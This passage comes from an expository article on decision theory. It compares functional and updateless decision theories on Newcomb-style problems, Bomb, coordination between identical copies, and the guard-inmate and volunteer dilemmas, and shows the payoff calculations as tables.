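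MacAskill also objects that FDT takes both boxes in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. In one such version, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor asks only where you come from. This predictor is in the same position as the one in Neal's philosophy student case, and defenders can accept two-boxing here as Neal does there. MacAskill replies that they then lose much of the original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. This is a fair complaint against anyone persuaded only by the one-boxers' wealth.

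A related objection concerns borderline predictors. Suppose a process inside you affects both your choice and the contents of the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the process fills the box directly, but presumably recommends taking one if another person inspects the process and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill finds it implausible that the advice flips at some exact degree of sophistication. But a theory that recommends the better of two options must flip somewhere, and CDT's advice also changes when a small physical change alters what causes what. If dependence comes in degrees, the expected utilities change smoothly even though the advice doesn't. FDT's defenders haven't yet said how to measure those degrees.

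### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case is an objection to not updating. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will certainly burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life ahead of you, so you have no reputation to protect and will never face another predictor.

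The story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. Schmied's restatement clarifies this by having the predictor forecast what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left. If there is no bomb, you can take Left at no cost.

| On seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected loss by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | no bomb, loses nothing | bomb, burns to death | one trillion-trillionth of the cost of dying |
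| Take Right | bomb, loses $100 | no bomb, loses nothing | almost exactly $100 |

Taking Left has the smaller expected loss unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. If death counts as a $1,000,000 loss, as in the hitchhiker problem, the expected loss from Left is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. FDT therefore recommends Left, even to someone looking at the bomb. This recommendation depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. With death valued the same way, FDT recommends Right once her error rate exceeds about 0.01%, so it would recommend Right if she were correct 99% of the time.

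MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's outcome to choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks a version for near-certainty would do just as well, which would answer the objection that nobody is ever entirely certain.

A defender of FDT can reply that anyone who invokes the principle assumes what is in dispute. An agent who follows it ignores the prior after seeing the boxes, so the principle also rules out leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb and paying in counterfactual mugging. On this view, someone who adopts the policy of choosing Left and then sees a bomb is like a gambler who lost a good bet at excellent odds. But the gambler can't do anything once the dice have landed, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still save her life by paying $100. Defenders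 have to say that she should refuse to pay, which is much harder to accept than the claim that her policy was good.

The objection to Left has little to do with logical counterfactuals, because updateless EDT also recommends Left, and so does updateless CDT if the predictor built her simulation by examining the agent. Someone who rejects Left should therefore reject all three theories, and improving FDT's graph wouldn't answer the objection. If someone objects only to supposing mathematical falsehoods, they could adopt updateless EDT, but they would then have to accept Left.

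### How to score a decision theory

A reader of Schwarz's review defends FDT on similar grounds, arguing that the situations in which an FDT agent does worse can't arise if predictors are perfect, and are rare if predictors are very good. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doesn't think this is the right test. He would compare how well theories do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them, and on that measure selfish CDT agents usually do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

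For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Like the traveller who cares about keeping his word, a twin who values the other's money as much as her own will cooperate under CDT. This answers the practical question of what to build, but by changing what the agents want.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they have found, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Schwarz replies that each side will interpret "depends" to suit itself. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as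 the copy does, the FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare this agent with a CDT agent facing a copy of itself, but they have no general method for converting one problem into the other.

Sjölander scores a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow it. He uses this score to defend a new proposal, personal decision theory (PDT). In his models, EDT and CDT use averages over a population, while PDT tells each agent to choose the act that would bring *that agent* the most utility. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. If everyone follows CDT and knows only these averages, everyone smokes, which is the wrong choice for 40% of them. Under PDT, everyone makes the right choice.

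Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than PDT under two assumptions. The first is that agents' beliefs are correct, which for PDT means that each agent knows exactly how much utility every act would bring it. The second is that the theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it chooses. Given these assumptions, the theorem is not very surprising, since nobody can do better than a person who knows the result of every option and picks the best one.

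Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may detect the theory itself. Sjölander says the theorem doesn't apply there, so it doesn't support two-boxing. PDT takes both boxes, because an agent that knows everything relevant about its own situation knows that doing so will bring it $1,000 more. In this respect PDT updates as fully as a theory can. Sjölander, however, scores a theory by imposing it on people and recomputing everything that follows, including the predictor's forecast, much as updateless CDT does with a policy. If the predictor treats PDT and CDT alike, PDT scores lower than EDT whenever CDT does.

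## Choosing an action or choosing a whole policy

UDT1 and action-level FDT each choose only the output for the observation the agent has actually made. In February 2010, Dai reported a counterexample to his earlier assumption that choosing each output well in this way would produce the best overall policy.

### Two numbered copies

Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must then choose option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and otherwise neither gets anything.

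People find this problem easy. One commenter matched A with 1 and B with 2, and trusted his copy to do the same. Dai asked whether UDT1's rule leads to such an answer.

The copy with the number 1 has to work out what would follow if S returned A on the input "1", which depends on what S returns on the input "2". Suppose that if S(1) is A, then S(2) is also A. By symmetry, if S(1) is B, then S(2) is B, so both options are worth nothing. If the two outputs instead always differ, both options are worth $10. In either case, the copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. The other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

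The copy could also assume that the other is equally likely to choose A or B, independent of its own choice. Each option is then worth $5, so they tie again. If both copies break the tie by tossing a coin, they differ half the time and get $5 each on average. If both break it alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing. A coordinated policy, such as choosing A if numbered 1 and B if numbered 2, pays each of them $10 every time.

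Action-level FDT has the same trouble. Copy 1's best output depends only on what copy 2 chooses, whereas in transparent Newcomb the agent's best output for a full box didn't depend on what it would do with an empty one. If *q* is the probability that copy 2 chooses A, then choosing A is worth (1 − *q*) × $10 to copy 1, and choosing B is worth *q* × $10.

### Choosing the mapping first

Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, puts its input aside and looks for the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Only then does it look up what that mapping assigns to the input it received. McAllister writes the expected utility of a mapping *f* as:

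EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here M gives the probability of E if the algorithm implemented the whole mapping *f*, and the other symbols mean what they did for UDT1. The algorithm calculates EU(*f*) for every mapping it might be implementing, picks the best one, *f*\*, and returns *f*\*(X) on input X.

Unlike in UDT1, the mathematical intuition in UDT1.1 doesn't take the input as an argument, so both copies do the same calculation whatever their numbers. McAllister notes that an algorithm that remembers *f*\* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

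| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, and the copies must settle on the same one. If copy 1 followed the third row and copy 2 the fourth, both would choose A. Identical programs avoid this if they break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking whichever mapping comes first alphabetically. A similar rule made UDT1 fail because each copy applied it to its own action instead of to a mapping. Copies that broke the tie between mappings at random would be back to $5 each.

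Two agents with different programs may not share a rule. McAllister asked in the comments what would happen if Omega labelled one agent with a spade and the other with a club. Someone suggested using the conventional order of the suits, and someone else found 4,090 web pages that listed spades first and 2,950 that listed clubs first. If each agent adopted one of the two orders with those frequencies, they would agree 51% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

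Coordination is harder still when agents have different preferences. Dai considers a game in which two agents each choose C or D and get nothing if they match. If they differ, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose which. UDT1.1 can't rank these two outcomes because the agents have no common utility function for it to maximise. Dai concludes that if reasoning about logical correlations can't always coordinate even two copies with the same goals, it may never produce fair outcomes between strangers. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that UDT only really makes sense where there is a single agent and no troublesome uncertainty about mathematics. UDT1.1 can still handle identical agents that share goals but have different roles, such as a guard and an inmate.

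### Could UDT1 already succeed?

McAllister objected that UDT1 doesn't need the revision. Dai's original proposal leaves the mathematical intuition M unspecified, and with a suitable M the two copies coordinate. McAllister's example assigns these consequences, each with probability 1:

| | If it chose A | If it chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | copy 2 chooses B, $10 each | copy 2 chooses B, $0 |
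| Copy 2 | copy 1 chooses A, $0 | copy 1 chooses A, $10 each |

Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The beliefs in the table are also sensible. If someone tampered with copy 1 to make it choose B, copy 2 would still choose B, as copy 1 expects.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the right answer first and then written an M that led to it. The same method could "prove" that UDT1 makes the best or the worst possible choice in any problem.

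McAllister answered with three conditions on M that don't mention the right answer. M must assign certainty to one outcome for each output. The agent must get the utility that it expects based on M. Changing one copy's output while leaving the other's alone must produce the result that M predicts. McAllister checked every possible version of M and found that only two satisfy all three conditions. One leads to A for 1 and B for 2, the other leads to the reverse, and the agent wins with either.

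Nesov replied that an agent with no reason to prefer one of these to the other shouldn't be certain of either. He also thought that M should be a general method of reasoning rather than something a designer selects for each game. McAllister accepted that the designer would still need a tie-breaking rule, and he wasn't optimistic that the conditions would work in general.

A small change to the payoffs shows that they don't. Suppose that A for 1 and B for 2 still pays $10 each, but the reverse pays $1 each. Let M assign probability 1 to copy 1 choosing B and copy 2 choosing A. Copy 1 then expects $1 from B and nothing from A, so it chooses B. Copy 2 chooses A for the same reason. Every expectation is correct, including those about what would happen if one copy deviated, so this M satisfies McAllister's conditions. But each copy gets $1 when it could have had $10. UDT1.1 compares $10 with $1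 directly and has no tie to break.

The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Players with identical goals can be stuck in a poor equilibrium, and accurate beliefs about each other help keep them there.

How badly UDT1 does also depends on how M reasons. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press. Each gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. An agent that searches for proofs, as in Slepnev's model, can't easily prove that obeying leads to any particular payoff, because the other player may have received a different instruction. An agent that uses probabilities can easily see that obeying is better. If the other player obeys with probability *r*, whatever the agent does, obeying is worth $100 + *r* × $400 and disobeying is worth *r* × $100. So UDT1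 can fail or succeed here depending on the version of M, while UDT1.1 succeeds with either.

### One agent in two rooms

A commenter in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* called FDT a downgrade from UDT1.1, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to say the difference arises only in dilemmas with several agents. Another commenter rebutted the first criticism by pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares say in their footnotes that they too prefer choosing policies. The second criticism led to an exchange with Soares, whose answers someone else posted.

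Every case Soares knew of that required choosing a policy involved coordination between several agents. He added that much of what people had credited to choosing policies, such as refusing blackmail, comes from not updating.

One reply gives three versions of a problem with coloured rooms:

- *Coordination.* Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons.
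- *Amnesia.* One person wakes up in a red room on one day and a blue room on another, with no memory of the other day. They get $100 if they press different buttons on the two days.
- *Prediction.* One person wakes up once, in a red room or a blue one. A predictor works out which button they would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and they get $100 if it differs from the one they press.

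A policy of pressing A in red rooms and B in blue rooms wins in all three versions. An agent that chooses only its output for "red" needs to know its output for "blue", just as copy 1 needed to know about copy 2. If it thinks the other output is equally likely to be A or B, it expects $50 from either button. This difficulty arises in all three versions, even though only the first has two people in it and the agent acts only once in the third.

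The other example makes the agent's payoff depend entirely on predictions. The agent will learn the value of some mathematical quantity O, which is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows the agent's source code but not O. She forecasts *p*₀, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and *p*₁, the probability that it takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility is:

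*p*₀ − 100 × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

It gains a little from taking action 1 when O is 0, but loses heavily if it behaves differently in the two cases. For an agent that never randomises, an accurate predictor's forecasts are all 0 or 1:

| | Action 0 if O is 1 | Action 1 if O is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 0 if O is 0** | 0 | −100 |
| **Action 1 if O is 0** | −99 | 1 |

The best policy is to take action 1 whether O is 0 or 1. But suppose the agent chooses one output at a time. If it learns that O is 0, action 1 is better only if it is at least 49.5% confident that it would also have taken action 1 if O had been 1. If it learns that O is 1, the threshold is 50%. So whichever value it learns, an agent that expects it would have taken action 0 given the other value takes action 0. Its expectations are accurate, as they were for the copies that got $1, but its utility is 0 when it could have been 1.

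The answer changes if the agent can randomise and choose any values for *p*₀ and *p*₁. For a given *p*₁, the best *p*₀ is *p*₁ + 0.005, capped at 1. For a given *p*₀, the best *p*₁ equals *p*₀. If the agent has accurate beliefs about both, both conditions hold only when *p*₀ and *p*₁ are 1, which is the best policy. An agent that started with both at 0 and kept adjusting each to the other would reach this policy after 200 rounds.

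This kind of agent risks having inaccurate beliefs. Suppose that on learning that O is 0, it would expect *p*₁ to be 0.3 and so choose 0.305 for *p*₀. On learning that O is 1, it would expect *p*₀ to be 0.6 and choose 0.6 for *p*₁. Its utility would then be about −8.4. The commenter who devised the problem said only that CDT-style interventions aren't guaranteed to solve it, whereas choosing a policy is. This claim holds whether or not the agent can randomise.

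Soares hadn't thought of putting such problems in terms of predictors, and he agreed that the claim about multi-agent dilemmas was incorrect. He proposed a weaker one, that choosing policies matters only in problems that one can *turn into* multi-agent problems. By these he meant problems where winning requires the agent's instances to coordinate before any of them observes anything. The coloured rooms problem requires this, whereas in transparent Newcomb each instance can wait for its observation and then decide what to do.

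The weaker claim is probably true, but it is nearly true by definition. One can treat the agent in the red room and the agent in the blue room as two players with the same goals, and do the same for any set of observations. The claim then means that policies matter when the best output for one observation depends on the output for another. This is still a useful test, and it explains why the simpler formula gave the right answers to the problems Yudkowsky and Soares worked through.

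### The cost of searching through policies

Choosing a whole policy takes a lot of computation. With *k* actions and *n* possible observations, there are *k*ⁿ policies, so the number grows exponentially with *n*. Two actions and ten observations make 1,024 policies, and two actions and thirty observations make more than a billion. UDT1 would compare only the two actions in either case.

Choosing a policy gets much harder if the agent remembers what it has seen. Suppose it receives one of two signals each day for ten days and takes one of two actions after each signal. It could face 2,046 different histories, and the number of possible policies has 616 digits. In general there are no shortcuts, because an environment could reward one policy and punish every other. An agent could find that policy only by checking them all or by already knowing about it.

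Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, looks for a version of UDT that an agent with limited computing power could run, and starts by asking when an agent can choose its outputs separately and still get the best policy. The simplest case is when the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each output, as with the walker's barometer. When the terms interact, as they do for the numbered copies, the policy may not be *globally* optimal even if each output is *locally* optimal, meaning best given the other outputs.

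Diffractor therefore restricts the environments that the agent has to handle. In a "locally affine" environment, a small change in how the agent acts in one situation has the same effect on what it observes in another, whatever the rest of its policy is. Describing such an environment takes far fewer numbers than before, though the count still grows exponentially with the length of the history. The example with ten daily signals needs roughly two million. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth part of the series, cuts this to roughly two thousand by recording only how each later action affects the utility that the agent expected earlier. For example, the agent may know from experience that keeping secrets usually helps, without knowing exactly which situations it improves.

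Even in these environments, the agent can't always choose its outputs separately. Diffractor's "surprise game" offers a safe payoff of 0.5 or a fight with a monster. The fight pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals the probability *p* that the agent fights. The expected utility is:

(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

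The expected utility is highest when *p* is 1/4, where it equals 9/16. It isn't linear in *p*, although the chance of each event is, so whether fighting a little more often would help depends on how often the agent already fights.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to improve its policy gradually instead of trying to find the best one. The agent estimates its current policy, works out which action it would gain most from taking slightly more often, and takes that action. In the surprise game, it fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise plays safe. If it predicts itself well, its estimate of how often it fights should settle near 1/4. Predicting itself well is a demanding requirement, which Diffractor hopes to meet with the methods from *Logical Induction*.

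Climbing finds a policy that no small change would improve, which may not be the best one. In the version of the copies problem that pays $10 or $1, copies that began with even guesses would climb to the $10 policy. If each was more than 10/11 confident that the other would follow the $1 policy, they would climb to that instead. With Dai's original payoffs, copies that guessed exactly evenly wouldn't move, since neither could gain by changing its own odds, but the slightest imbalance would start them moving one way or the other. Diffractor expects, by analogy and without proof, that such traps will matter less when an agent has a great many situations to adjust for, because similar methods work well for training neural networks.

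Diffractor planned ten posts and meant to present the algorithm in the eighth, but the series lists only five. As of the fourth post, the algorithm still couldn't take its beliefs directly from a logical inductor.

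## Identical agents assigned different roles

In the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins run the same program and have the same information. Soares and Fallenstein's graph of this case has one node for the algorithm, A(), with an arrow to each twin's action. The algorithm takes no input, so it has only one output to choose, and a selfish agent following UDT cooperates. If the twins learn different things, the algorithm receives a different input for each twin and may return different outputs. Dai's numbered copies were in this position, but they always got the same payoff and only had to coordinate. Twins in different roles can also have opposed interests.

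### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a game called the twin guard-inmate dilemma. Someone copies a deterministic agent and randomly makes one of the pair a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its role and must then cooperate or defect without communicating.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
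| **Inmate defects** | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position, but this bonus doesn't affect either player's incentives. Each gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 4 if the other defects. CDT therefore recommends defecting in both roles, which leaves the guard with 0 and the inmate with −1. If both cooperated, the guard would get 4 and the inmate 3.

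According to the essay, FDT does no better. An FDT agent responds to an observation by changing which variable it sets, so the guard sets FDT(guard) and the inmate sets FDT(inmate). A function can return one action for "guard" and another for "inmate" without contradiction, so neither variable depends on the other. The guard therefore treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same.

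Agents that always cooperated in this game, whatever their role, would get more. The essay concludes that an agent that saw the game coming would want to follow a theory that chooses whole policies, such as UDT1.1, instead of FDT. This would be embarrassing for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They criticise CDT for advising agents to stop following it, and the essay quotes that criticism against them.

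Since one program produces both outputs, one might expect them to be connected, and the essay allows that some further computation, C, might have an arrow to each. But an intervention on FDT(guard) cuts the arrow from C to it, without changing the inmate's output. Conditioning would leave that arrow in place, so the guard's output would be evidence about C, and so about what the inmate does. An agent following EDT would cooperate even after learning its role, provided it thought its twin more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to match its action, whichever action it took.

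*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* makes a similar argument about two agents that run slightly different functions. Here the agents run the same function on different inputs, so making them more exact copies wouldn't help.

### Does the role make a relevant difference?

The graph may not need two variables. The guard's bonus cancels out of every comparison between cooperating and defecting, so the difference between the roles doesn't affect which action is better.

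Yudkowsky and Soares ignore differences of this kind in two examples near the end of their paper. In the first, an agent would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but enjoys skipping each trip as much as receiving $1,000. An agent following CDT never goes, because going today doesn't make it go next week. An agent following FDT goes, because it reasons that if nothing relevant distinguishes this week's decision from next week's, it will decide the same way both times. In the second, an agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and receives $1,000,000 if it and nine others all vote. In a group of FDT agents, each one votes because it recognises that the others will reason as it does.

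The date is an observation, though, and so is the name on a voter's card. On a strict reading of the published equation, each trip to the gym and each voter would have a separate variable. The agent would take the other trips or votes as given, so the argument for going or voting would fail. If the date is irrelevant, the guard's bonus presumably is too. With a single variable for both roles, the guard would compare 4 with 0, the inmate would compare 3 with −1, and both would cooperate.

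This defence of FDT is incomplete, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for deciding which differences are relevant. Merging the variables isn't always right, since the numbered copies needed to choose different options. But even if the guard and the inmate have separate variables, FDT doesn't necessarily recommend defecting.

### Counting both roles

An agent that updates on its role defects. The guard discards the worlds in which it is the inmate and finds that defecting raises its payoff from 4 to 6, or from −4 to 0. The inmate's gains are the same. An agent that forgets only what depends on its own output also defects. Its role came from a random process that its output doesn't influence, so it remembers the role, as it would remember how Omega's coin landed.

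The published equation does not condition on the observation, although some of the surrounding text is ambiguous. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that FDT is updateless, and says that FDT's problems would otherwise be much worse. An updateless agent that learns it is the guard still gives half its weight to being the inmate. In the worlds where it is the inmate, the guard is its twin, which runs the same function on the input "guard". The agent's choice of FDT(guard) therefore determines its own action in half of its prior and its twin's action in the other half.

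Suppose that FDT(inmate) is "cooperate". If FDT(guard) is also "cooperate", the agent gets 4 in the worlds where it is the guard and 3 in the worlds where it is the inmate, for an average of 3.5. If FDT(guard) is "defect", it gets 6 as the guard but −5 as the inmate, and the average falls to 0.5. The same calculation for every pair of outputs gives:

| Output for "guard" | Output for "inmate" | Payoff as guard | Payoff as inmate | Average by the prior |
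|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The guard's cooperation raises the average by 3 if the inmate cooperates and by 1 if the inmate defects. The same is true with the roles reversed. Action-level FDT therefore recommends cooperating in both roles, and the agent doesn't need to know what it would do in the other role.

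The essay is wrong to conclude that the agents should defect because their outputs are independent. The outputs may well be independent, but that makes defecting the better choice only for an agent that counts its payoff in one role and ignores the other, and an updateless agent counts both.

The essay's conclusion would follow if the guard's graph measured utility by *the guard's* payoff instead of by the agent's payoff in whichever role it has. The guard would then defect whatever probability it gave to being the inmate. But such an agent has in effect updated, since learning its role has changed its goals instead of its probabilities. Dai's version of UDT rules this out, because the program has its utility function before it receives any input.

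Policy-level FDT and UDT1.1 compare all four pairs of outputs and choose to cooperate in both roles. An agent that chose a policy after updating on its role would still defect. A guard would choose the policy that is best for the guard, in which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates, and would expect 6. An inmate would choose the reverse and expect 5. Both would therefore defect, and the guard would get 0 and the inmate −1. In this game, whether the agent updates matters more than whether it chooses an action or a policy.

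### When the payoffs change

The agreement between action-level and policy-level FDT depends on the payoffs. Let *T* be the inmate's payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* its payoff if both cooperate, *P* its payoff if both defect, and *S* its payoff for cooperating against a defector. In any prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The guard's bonus adds 0.5 to each average, so the averages are:

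- *R* + 0.5 if both cooperate
- (*T* + *S*)/2 + 0.5 if only one cooperates
- *P* + 0.5 if both defect

An agent that keeps its prior and sets one output should therefore cooperate with a cooperator if 2*R* exceeds *T* + *S*, and with a defector if *T* + *S* exceeds 2*P*. Both conditions hold in the essay's game, where 2*R* is 6, *T* + *S* is 0 and 2*P* is −2, but each fails in some other prisoner's dilemmas.

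Suppose mutual defection had a higher payoff, with *P* = 1.6 instead of −1. The inmate would get 1.6 and the guard 2.6, for an average of 2.1. If one twin defects, it is now better by the prior for the other to defect too, because the average is 2.1 if it defects and 0.5 if it cooperates. An agent that expects itself to defect in either role will therefore defect, which makes its expectations accurate. It will cooperate only if it is more than about 35% confident that its twin in the other role will cooperate. An agent that chooses a policy compares 3.5 for mutual cooperation with 2.1 for mutual defection and cooperates, whatever it expected beforehand.

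The essay's criticism of action-level FDT is correct in this game. Before being copied, an agent that expected to get stuck at mutual defection would sacrifice a payoff of up to 1.4 to become an agent that chooses policies.

Now suppose *P* is −1 again, but the temptation to defect, *T*, is 13 instead of 5. If the guard defects and the inmate cooperates, the guard gets 14 and the inmate gets −5, for an average of 4.5. The average is also 4.5 if the inmate defects and the guard cooperates. Both policies beat mutual cooperation, which still averages 3.5, so always cooperating is no longer the best rule.

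Policy-level FDT recommends one of the two unequal policies, and identical agents can pick the same one if they break ties by the same fixed rule. Under action-level FDT, an agent does the opposite of what it expects from its twin. If both twins expect the other to cooperate, both defect, and they average −0.5.

| Payoffs | Agent that updates on its role | Action-level FDT, keeping the prior | Policy-level FDT |
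|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| *P* raised to 1.6 | both defect | both cooperate or both defect, depending on expectations | both cooperate |
| *T* raised to 13 | both defect | each does the opposite of what it expects from the other | one cooperates and one defects |

### One volunteer in a thousand

loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, describes a larger game in which the best policy is unequal. A thousand identical, deterministic agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000. Volunteers get nothing back. When the agents all have the same observations, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or nobody does and they get nothing. Every reasonable theory recommends not volunteering.

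Each agent now has a serial number from 1 to 1,000, which doesn't affect the payoffs but lets agents with different numbers act differently. Agents following CDT or EDT still never volunteer. Policy-level FDT recommends a policy under which exactly one agent, chosen by serial number, volunteers, so the average payoff is just under $999,000.

Without serial numbers, agents that could randomise would also do well. The best probability of volunteering is about 0.7%, which gives an average of about $992,100. The shortfall comes from unnecessary volunteers, about six on average, and from the one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody volunteers. Serial numbers avoid both losses, but only if all the agents select the same volunteer. A thousand policies tie for best, and agents with different tie-breaking rules might produce several volunteers or none. A commenter on the essay doubts that a good decision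 theory must be able to choose a side when it has no reason to prefer one, and suggests tossing a coin.

loops isn't sure what action-level FDT recommends here, but suspects that it never recommends volunteering, because the agents have different observations and so make independent decisions. This is the guard-inmate argument again, with the same gap. Take an agent that learns it is number 7 but keeps its prior, which gives it only one chance in a thousand of being number 7. If no other number volunteers, then having number 7 do so costs the agent $1 with probability 0.001 and gains it $1,000,000 with probability 0.999. If another number is already going to volunteer, a second volunteer reduces the agent's average by about $1,000. So the agent should volunteer unless it is more than about 99.9% sure that someone else will.

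But the same reasoning applies to every number. If each agent expects all the others to hold back, all thousand volunteer and lose $1 each, which is worse than the result under CDT. The agents go wrong because each one chooses its output separately, even though each takes full account of the worlds in which it has other numbers.

The designated volunteer also has a stronger complaint than the inmate. With the essay's payoffs, mutual cooperation leaves both roles better off than mutual defection, since the guard gets 4 instead of 0 and the inmate gets 3 instead of −1. The volunteer, however, loses $1 and would have lost nothing if nobody had volunteered. loops compares this with counterfactual mugging, in which the person who pays would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

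### Roles known in advance

As loops points out, an agent that already knows its serial number may not want to commit to FDT, because the tie-breaking rule might select it as the volunteer. The guard and the inmate both benefit from cooperating when each role is equally likely, but that result also depends on what the agent knows when it commits.

Suppose that the original agent cares only about its own payoff and will become the guard with probability *g*. Cooperating in both roles is worth 4*g* + 3(1 − *g*), or 3 + *g*. Defecting as the guard and cooperating as the inmate is worth 6*g* − 5(1 − *g*), or 11*g* − 5. Of these two policies, cooperating in both roles is better when *g* is below 0.8. When *g* is above 0.8, the agent's best policy is to defect as the guard and cooperate as the inmate. When *g* is below 0.2, its best policy is the reverse.

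In the extreme case, the original knows that it will be the guard and its copy will be the inmate. The unequal policy then gives the original 6 and the copy −5. If the original could rewrite its program before the copying, it would want to install a rule that makes any inmate cooperate. Even CDT would recommend this, because doing so would cause the copy to cooperate. The copy would then have no decision to make, just as the traveller had none once he had handed over his bank card.

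It is much less clear why a copy that can still deliberate should go along with this. The answer depends partly on what the original wanted. If it wanted a high payoff for the original in particular, then the copy inherits that goal and has every reason to cooperate. But a selfish agent wants a high payoff for *itself*. Philosophers call such a goal *indexical*, because what it refers to depends on who has it. A copy that inherits this goal wants a high payoff for the copy, and its best policy has the guard cooperate and the inmate defect. Each twin then follows its own best policy, so both defect and the original gets 0 instead of 6.

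A strict defender of updatelessness could say that the copy should choose by the beliefs it remembers having before the copying, including certainty that it would be the guard. A policy chosen from those beliefs gives no weight to the inmate's payoff, so the copy would cooperate and accept −5. This is a greater demand on the copy than Omega makes of the person who pays in counterfactual mugging, who had an even chance of winning $10,000. The copy never had a chance of benefiting as the guard, and it did not exist when the original was choosing the policy.

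The twins could also choose their policy based on the beliefs they have just after the copying. If the copy is perfect, both twins wake with the same memories, and neither knows which twin it is until someone tells them their roles. Each can then give equal weight to being the guard and being the inmate, and both will cooperate. Learning their roles gives them no evidence about the payoffs or the rest of the world.

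| Beliefs from which selfish twins choose | Guard's action | Inmate's action | Guard gets | Inmate gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original's, before the copying | defect | cooperate | 6 | −5 |
| Each twin's, before it learns its role | cooperate | cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Each twin's, after it learns its role | defect | defect | 0 | −1 |

Choosing just before the twins learn their roles gives the highest total payoff, 7, but neither UDT nor FDT has a rule that selects this moment. The original would prefer to choose earlier if it could bind the copy. If it couldn't, it would be better off with an arrangement the copy also had reason to follow, which would give it 4 instead of the 0 it would get if the copy refused.

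### What remains of the self-endorsement charge

A commenter called Menotim replied to the guard-inmate essay by quoting the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. Menotim pointed out that this version solves the problem, while simpler versions of both UDT and FDT still have it.

The essay's author accepted the reply and suggested how to draw the graph. A policy node would have an arrow to each of the agent's outputs, and its possible values would be all the combinations of those outputs. The agent would set this node and calculate expected utility using its prior. The author also added a correction at the top of the essay, saying that the charge applies to the formulation in the paper but not necessarily to the one Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. The author found it a little disappointing that the paper had not used the better formulation.

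The correction rightly exempts policy-level FDT, but it still criticizes the published equation too broadly. With the essay's own payoffs, an agent that follows that equation and keeps its prior cooperates in both roles, so it would gain nothing by switching. The criticism is correct for other games, including the one with *P* = 1.6, the numbered copies and the volunteers. In each of these, an agent following action-level FDT can do worse than it would have with a policy it could have adopted beforehand.

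In the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an agent that follows it would not want to replace it. The games above are counterexamples for action-level FDT, since they are fair by the paper's informal standard: the payoffs depend only on what the agents do. An agent that discovered this would not have to switch to UDT. It could keep FDT's graph and choose policies instead of actions, much as Dai revised UDT1 without giving up the mathematical intuition.

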